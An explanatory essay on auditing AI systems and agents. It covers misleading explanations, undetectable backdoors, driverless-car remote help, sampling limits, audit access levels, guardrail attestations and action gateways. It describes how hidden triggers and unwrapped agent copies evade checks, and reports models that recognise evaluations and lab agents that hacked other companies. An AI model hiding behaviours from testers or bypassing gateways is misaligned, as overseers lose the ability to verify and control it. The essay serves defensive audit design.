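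The coverage result holds only if a violation can go unrecorded. If the agent's computers can reach the outside world only through a gateway that logs everything, transfer C would appear in the gateway's log. But then somebody has to establish that no traffic can bypass the gateway, and an outsider usually cannot.

### A false reason that fits the facts

An explanation of a decision is a poor substitute for a record of it, because the explanation can be false. Suppose the insurer tells a client that it referred her claim because her photographs were unclear, when its software refers everyone from her postcode. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

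Software can automatically produce a misleading explanation for a model's decision. The real model first decides the case using all its inputs, including the features the provider wants to hide. The software then finds a substitute model that ignores those features but gives the same decision in this one case, and explains the substitute instead. For any yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible models that ignore the hidden features could serve as the substitute, because each one that gives the same decision has an opposite that does not.

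The client can confirm that her photographs were unclear and that the insurer referred her claim, but not that unclear photographs always lead to a referral. She therefore cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.

Two cases can. If two claims are identical in everything the insurer admits to using, but it refers only one of them, something else must have made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists whenever the hidden features affect any decision. (The broker would still have to submit each claim more than once, in case the system's decisions vary at random.)

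To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They then gave each test customer the personal details of another real customer and checked whether the predicted credit risk changed.

| Details swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
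| Those two, plus age, employment and foreigner status | 4.25% | 107 |

(The paper gives 2,555 and 160 pairs, but those are the numbers for a 99.9% chance.)

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the problem undermines explaining decisions remotely. That is right for a single applicant, but too pessimistic for a broker that already planned to submit 500 claims. The broker's main difficulty is guessing which feature the insurer is hiding. The insurer could also block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical claims, or protect itself by writing that it referred the claim "mainly" because of the photographs. Even if the broker finds no such pair, a rarer hidden rule is still possible.

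### Rare and secret triggers

Suppose the insurer's system skips human review for one claim in a million, because of some unusual combination of details. The broker would need to test about 3 million random claims for a 95% chance of including such a claim. With 500 claims, the chance is 0.05%. In the other 99.95% of cases, the broker's results would look just like those from a system that never skips a review.

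Someone who deliberately hides a behaviour can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a tester sending a billion queries a second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues defined this limit precisely in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret input switches on. They call it black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one using queries alone. As usual in computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

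They showed how to build such backdoors with digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the result holds for any class of model. The result depends on the cryptography, so a tester who could forge signatures could find the backdoor.

Many backdoors are far simpler. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes several methods that search for them using only a model's answers. A tester should use such methods, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of trigger they can detect.

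A rare trigger can also be unintended. The insurer's review queue may work well until a storm brings in 5,000 claims in a day and those that reach a time limit are approved unread. The broker cannot test for this failure because it cannot create a storm.

### Six common claims

The table applies these limits to promises that providers make about their controls.

| Claim | What an outside test can show | What stays open | Record that would settle it |
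|---|---|---|---|
| "This threshold is in force for everyone" | That a decision broke the stated threshold, if the interface returns the real score | Whether other customers get a different threshold, or the scores are false | The model version, score and threshold for every decision, in a form the provider cannot alter |
| "Every case passes the gate" | That a particular case bypassed it | Cases that left no trace outside the provider | The log of a second system that every case must pass through, matched with the gate's log |
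| "A qualified person understood the case" | How often reviewers catch seeded errors, or that a reply came too fast for anyone to have read the file | What the reviewer understood in a particular case | None; proof of qualifications, an independent approval record and the material on the reviewer's screen come closest |
| "Stop reaches every copy" | Whether the copies that the tester started have stopped | Copies on other machines or at other companies | A complete list of running copies from whoever operates the computers, with their activity after the stop |
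| "No action goes unlogged" | That the log lacks a marked action | Actions that no other record covers | An independent record that every action must reach |
| "Our internal systems have the same controls" | Almost nothing, unless something goes wrong in public | Whether the controls exist, work and are switched on | Settings, logs and test results from the internal systems, checked by someone with access to them |

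Understanding is a special case because outside tests cannot observe what is in a person's head. Zhao notes that even a flawless approval record does not show what the approver understood. The insurer could require its assessors to write down their reasons, but an assessor can copy a reason from the model's output. Seeding errors to see whether assessors catch them gives better evidence, but it measures how well a team usually performs and cannot show that assessor 14 understood a particular client's claim.

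Outside testers cannot query internal deployments because they have no accounts on them. Two AI companies could offer identical public services while only one restricts the agents its own staff use, and outside tests would not reveal the difference. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's internal controls only because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a claim is judged "undecidable", but does not answer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal in effect placed it on Uber, which lost because it could not show that its reviewers had influenced the decisions. That seems fair when only the company could have kept a record of that influence. Demanding proof of what a reviewer understood would be less fair, because no company could supply it.

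### How often people help driverless cars

Sometimes a company has the relevant record but withholds it. When a driverless car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a remote employee a request for advice. The number of requests is therefore evidence of how much the cars drive themselves.

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their staff helped the cars, per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changed the car's plan. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (31 March 2026), all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help.

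In their published replies, the companies avoided the question. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and potentially misleading. Nuro declined to give details, citing security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla left the question out of its list of answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages do not show the total number of interactions.

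Waymo said it tracks requests by city and time of day, but that the raw number is "not material" because its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. That is a reasonable objection to the raw number, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo did not give that figure either.

Staffing figures do not show how often Waymo's cars request remote help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Those agents work 11,760 hours a week in total, and Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the agents can spend at most about 10.6 seconds per mile. If a session takes ten seconds, they could handle roughly one request per mile, but the same staffing is also consistent with one request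 every 100 miles and agents waiting most of the time. Watching the cars from the pavement would not show the rate either, because a car can request advice and keep driving.

A related figure comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars asked the company's staff to confirm that they could cross. By about 5 p.m. requests were far above the usual number, replies had slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo (2026), responding to questions from California's transport regulator, reported 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself.

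Waymo cautioned that the count included stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that not every car had necessarily needed the help. The figure also covers one exceptional day, and Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. But the episode is a good example of an accidental rare trigger. A deferral control that usually got a prompt answer became a bottleneck when too many cars deferred at once. A tester taking a few hundred ordinary rides would not have found this.

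When a company refuses to publish a number, the number could be good or bad, so the claim that depends on it stays undecided. A single incident can still disprove a related claim. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The incident disproves any claim that the cars always ignore dangerous advice, but not the more careful wording in Waymo's letter, that the system "is designed to refuse" unsafe path suggestions.

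New reporting rules may not reveal how often cars ask for remote help. California's SB 1246 (GovBuddy, 2026) takes effect in July 2028. According to its official summary, companies will have to give the state quarterly data on crashes, immobilised vehicles and emergency responses, and the state will publish summary statistics. The summary does not mention requests for remote help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a federal bill with "robust reporting requirements", which could cover them. Any figure would still come from the companies' own logs, so a regulator would need some way to check it.

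### Is statistical confidence enough?

One objection is that Zhao demands too much. Zhao requires rules that are never wrong and does not consider sampling, whereas auditors, drug regulators and factory inspectors routinely accept a small risk of error.

A tester can answer the objection with random sampling if the claim is about a rate and the sample comes from a complete list of real cases that the provider did not write. The tester must also be able to tell whether the control worked in each sampled case. Suppose an outside mailing firm's list shows that the lender sent 20,000 decision letters in March. In April a tester draws 299 of them at random and finds an officer's approval for each in a record that the lender cannot alter. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the letters went out without approval.

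As with donated cases, the lender sees nothing it could recognise as a test. If a hidden trigger had let 3% of applications skip the officers, the sample would almost certainly have included some of those applications.

But nearly 200 letters could still lack an officer's approval, so the result does not support the claim that an officer approved *every* letter. If exactly one letter lacked approval, the tester would have to check 19,000 of the 20,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

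Accepting some errors also does not help when the evidence would be the same whether the claim is true or false. Suppose a rule is allowed to support a false claim at most 5% of the time. If each possible sample has the same probability whether the claim is true or false, the rule returns "supported" equally often in both cases. It can therefore support a true claim at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

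Cases missing from the list cause exactly this problem. If a share *m* of all cases is missing and at most a share *u* of the listed ones are bad, the overall share of bad cases could be as high as

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*.

If 5% of cases are missing and at most 1% of the rest are failures, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.95%, since every missing case might be a failure. If no outsider knows how many cases are missing, the sample sets no useful limit on the overall rate.

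Sampling past cases also reveals little about events that have not happened yet. If nobody used a secret trigger in March, even a check of all 20,000 letters would find nothing wrong, and whoever knows the trigger could still use it in May. Past cases likewise reveal little about whether a stop control would work on the provider's whole system if the provider has never used it on that scale.

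## Internal access and technical proofs

An auditor working inside a company can often look up what an outsider has to infer, such as what the model would have answered on a deferred claim. But there are several levels of inside access, and each lets the auditor settle different questions.

### What each level of access settles

The smallest step is for the insurer to return the confidence score, the threshold in force, and the version numbers of the model and the rules around it with each decision. If the scores are genuine, the broker can determine whether the system decided any of the broker's clients' claims with a confidence score below 0.90. Brokers who compare results may also discover that the insurer uses different thresholds for different customers.

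The broker can use a new version number as a cue to retest, but an unchanged number is little evidence that the system still behaves the same way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters, monitoring thresholds and rules for choosing between models. The insurer could change any of these without changing the model.

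The next level is access to settings and logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access and gives the example of a business that uses another company's model. The business has the logs, the instructions and the record of the agent's actions, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. Outside regulators called in after an incident typically start with black-box access and need the company's cooperation to get more.

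Settings and their change history show whether the insurer configured one threshold for everyone, and whether it approves unread claims after a time limit. The logs can also supply the comparison the broker lacked when it tested deferral. Insurers A and B looked the same from outside, but A's model would have been wrong on 18.5% of the claims it deferred and B's on 1%. If the logs contain the model's answers on deferred claims, an auditor can draw 50 from each insurer and have assessors decide them. The auditor should find about nine wrong model answers at A, and usually none or one at B. The final decisions on the same claims show how many of those mistakes the reviewers corrected, without anyone planting errors.

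Logs do not show whether a manager has told assessors never to overrule the model, as some managers did at Poland's employment service. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in several departments to compare what they do with the policy. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present, since employees may otherwise be afraid to answer honestly.

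Live drills test whether people can use a control. An auditor could arrive at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and ask the duty manager to halt the model. If the cloud provider supplies a list of running copies, the auditor can check that each one has stopped. This would show whether the stop reached every listed copy that night, but not whether it will work after the next update.

A programmer who reads the software's code may find a rare exception, such as a rule that skips review for one claim in a million, which the broker's tests would almost certainly miss. A model's weights are much harder to read than code. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable from outside. They also showed that in certain simple models a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights.

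### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's answers to their questions. They call for white-box access, which includes access to the model's weights and internal activity and the ability to train it further. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

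The first objection to black-box audits is that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it fully from a sample of answers. A tester who sees only the final output also cannot study the system's parts separately. For example, if a filter blocks every harmful answer in a test, the tester does not learn how often the model produces harmful answers, and therefore how much the result depends on the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

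With the weights, a tester can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a mistake, instead of trying changes blindly. Further training can reveal abilities that the developer has only suppressed. The tester can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations in which it does not. If white-box testers find that the model's internal activity contains no trace of the user's politics, they have stronger evidence that it cannot adapt its answers to them. (The paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet managed a thorough analysis of a large model.)

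Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask instead what access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its weights, each of which can reveal problems. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting.

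Two models with the same training data, procedure or architecture can behave differently. Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the product, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to test it. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. Black-box testing exposes few trade secrets, lets auditors try situations that have not happened yet, and is cheap to repeat. Auditors can also keep the same test when the company changes its technology.

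Software can behave differently when it is being tested, so they go too far in writing that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters could change their behaviour for the auditor. Volkswagen's cars recognised the emissions test and cut their emissions during it, and some language models can often tell an evaluation from real use.

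The two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and Casper and colleagues still want auditors to query the system. They mainly disagree about how much more access to require. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot tailor a test to every system they check. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

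For testing deferral and override controls, access to logs and staff usually matters more than access to model weights, because much of the control path lies outside the model. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, requires an independent bias audit within a year before the software is used, but Cen and Alur note that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor could therefore test the software thoroughly and never learn whether recruiters overrule it.

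Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test that starts from a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose the insurer claims an error rate under 1% and makes four errors in 299 automatic decisions, which is not enough evidence to prove or disprove the claim. The insurer then passes if the law presumes that it complies, but fails if it has to prove its claim. A regulator should therefore choose the presumption before the audit and give whoever carries the burden of proof a way to obtain the evidence.

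### From a three-week test to permanent inspection

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies with the most advanced models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
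| 2 | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
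| 4 | Hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new ways to evade inspection | Possibly several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they could easily accept a description of human review like the one that persuaded the first court in the Uber case. They would routinely compare such a description with records and interviews only from level 2 upward. In January 2026, the researchers thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought level 4 would be possible in late 2027 at the earliest.

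They also warn against "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and assuming that the others are like it. A company may restrict its public agent carefully while giving an internal one much broader permissions. An audit of the public agent would be accurate but would not test the claim that internal systems have the same controls.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that customers and outside researchers often notice behaviour that insiders miss because it does not appear in controlled tests. An auditor with full access to the insurer would still benefit from the broker's record of slow replies and reversed decisions.

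Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk:

- Auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never lets them copy the weights.
- They can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine nuclear facilities on site.
- Contracts and professional rules can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

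Brundage and colleagues also want test environments in which the company cannot see the auditors' questions, since it could otherwise prepare for them. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's information secret from the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

They say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This partly answers Zhao's question about who should bear the uncertainty, because any company that withholds a record it has would bear it.

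### Proving that a check ran

An auditor who reads the insurer's code does not know that the insurer runs the same code after the auditor leaves. An attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware saying which program ran, can close that gap. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestations to show that an agent's answer has passed through a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or actions. The agent itself stays secret. Their method has five steps:

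1. The developer publishes the guardrail and the "wrapper", a program that controls everything going into and out of the agent. It loads both into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the developer cannot alter unnoticed.
2. The hardware measures the published program by calculating its hash.
3. The developer loads its private agent. The wrapper sends the user's question to the agent and runs the guardrail on the exchange.
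4. The wrapper calculates a hash of the question and the final answer. The hardware signs a statement that contains this hash and the measurement of the program.
5. The user checks the signature, calculates the hash of the published program to compare it with the measurement, and does the same for the question and answer.

The researchers tried to cheat the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the signed statement 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The user's check detected all 210 changes. These were simple alterations that the method should catch by design, so the result shows that the software works as intended but doesn't rule out that a skilled attacker could break the enclave.

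They ran the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and reported an average added delay of 34%. That figure matches the test with a content safety guardrail, where the check took 30% longer and writing the answer took 38% longer. With a fact-checking guardrail, the increases were 28% and 25%. In the first test, writing an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, which most chatbot users would probably tolerate. Signing the statement added another tenth of a second.

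The computer running the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent. That is about $140 instead of $8 for a month of continuous use. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The extra cost might matter to a hobbyist but would be negligible for an insurer.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may be inaccurate. In the researchers' own test, the content safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it, so the user would receive a harmful answer with a valid proof.

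The proof also does not show that every answer or action went through the guardrail. If the developer runs a second copy of the agent without the wrapper, that copy's actions have no proofs, so someone who examines only the proofs will never see them. Even inside the enclave, a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run its own commands and avoid the check. The researchers therefore suggest loading the agent only as instructions that cannot run as a program.

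The lender could use the same technique for its threshold. A published program in an enclave would compare each score with 0.90 and sign the result. But if the lender's other software gave the program a score of 0.93 when the model had returned 0.71, the program would correctly approve the wrong number. The model would have to run inside the enclave too. The attestation could then also show which model had answered, which would help to detect the model swaps described earlier. (Zero-knowledge proofs can establish similar facts without secure hardware, but they are much slower.)

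Jin and colleagues still have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Their agent also used a third-party language model that ran outside the enclave, so the proof could show which service the wrapper had called but not what happened there. If an AI provider owned the cloud that signed its attestations, outsiders would have to trust the provider itself.

### A gate that every action must pass

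The missing guarantee is that no action can bypass the controls. *TrustBound* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about payments by AI agents as Zhao's proof does about logs. A payment that bypasses the controls can leave the reports unchanged, so inspecting the reports more carefully does not help. Payments have to pass through a mechanism that can detect and stop them.

That something is usually a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the outside world. Installing one is not enough, because an agent that knows the password to the client files may be able to open them directly. Designers have several ways to close such routes:

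- They can put the agent on a closed network whose only exit is the gateway.
- They can keep the passwords in the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes this as the strongest of its options, because a tool that avoids the gateway has no password to use.
- They can set up the receiving systems to accept connections only from the gateway, as in *Mandato* (2026).

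A mailing firm could likewise refuse to send any of the lender's decision letters without a valid attestation, so a letter that had skipped the threshold program would not go out.

*ZeroGate* (2026) suggests a test that an auditor could turn into a live drill. The tester tries to reach a protected system directly, using the agent's real credentials, then switches the gateway off and checks that no other program can carry out the protected action. If an email still goes out, there is another route. The drill should also cover automatic retries, background jobs and any spare credentials. Running a gateway that only monitors actions can reveal forgotten routes, but it cannot show that the gateway would have blocked anything.

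The timing of the gateway's permission check also matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A gateway that looked up the current limit just before the purchase would have blocked the purchase.

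*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) lists added delay, extra complexity and the risk of a single point of failure as drawbacks of gateways. A gateway that breaks down can either block every action, which preserves the control but may halt the business, or let every action through. If the insurer's gateway lets actions through unrecorded for 20 minutes, nobody can later use its log to confirm that every action in that period had approval.

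Privacy is a harder problem, because a gateway with access to every action also has access to clients' names, illnesses and debts. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that removing names may not be enough, because a rare pattern of events can still identify someone. The gateway in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore records the time, tool, type of operation and outcome without needing the content. But this record could not show that an email went to the approved recipient with the approved attachment.

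Zhao's rule of keeping only the fields needed for the decision is a sensible compromise. For an attachment, the gateway needs to store only a hash. But hashing a six-digit client number hides very little, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all million possible numbers.

Somebody other than the provider should run the gateway, because a provider that controls it can switch it off or edit its log. For the rented agent, the broker is a good candidate because it owns the client files and mailboxes. In an online marketplace, the marketplace operator could run the gateway. Reid and colleagues expect controls to move in this direction as agents from different organisations deal with each other, because no single organisation can oversee the whole exchange. Whoever runs the gateway also needs checking, for instance with marked actions, and should not depend on the provider for most of their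 income.

Even a well-run gateway covers only the systems connected to it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that gateway logs and attestations cannot show that nothing happened outside the system. For example, an employee could still read a client's file aloud over the telephone.

### Who can demand access

The European Commission has the strongest new powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their market access, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so they would not help a loan applicant with a complaint about the lender's own model.

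In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the rules already faced their first test, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It is therefore too early to say how much internal access the Commission will get in practice.

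Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Without a more precise definition, a company could call almost any arrangement appropriate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels to make the term more precise: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information.

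In the United States, access is mostly voluntary. Newsday reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. While the framework is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a review covers stop controls or human oversight.

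SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls, with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

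The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Its wording, "hire an external auditor", also doesn't specify what the auditor may see. A company could keep its promise with a level 1 audit that relies on the company's own statements, or it could give the auditor access to its logs, staff and internal systems. The auditor may also start before the standards exist, so the company and the auditor should agree on which claims to check and which records to use.

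Some companies invite outside evaluators to work inside the company temporarily. METR's October 2026 review of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents found gaps that only people with inside access could have seen. These evaluators can question staff and use the company's systems to investigate surprising answers, but the company decides whom to invite and can usually influence what they publish.

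The broker cannot compel access, but it can negotiate for it before signing a contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their own auditor can obtain it. The broker could ask the insurer for the score and version number with each decision, and for the right to have an auditor examine a random sample of deferred claims. It could demand from the software company an unannounced stop drill once a year and permission to route the agent's actions through its own gateway. A supplier that advertises its controls but refuses all of these requests should at least have to explain why.
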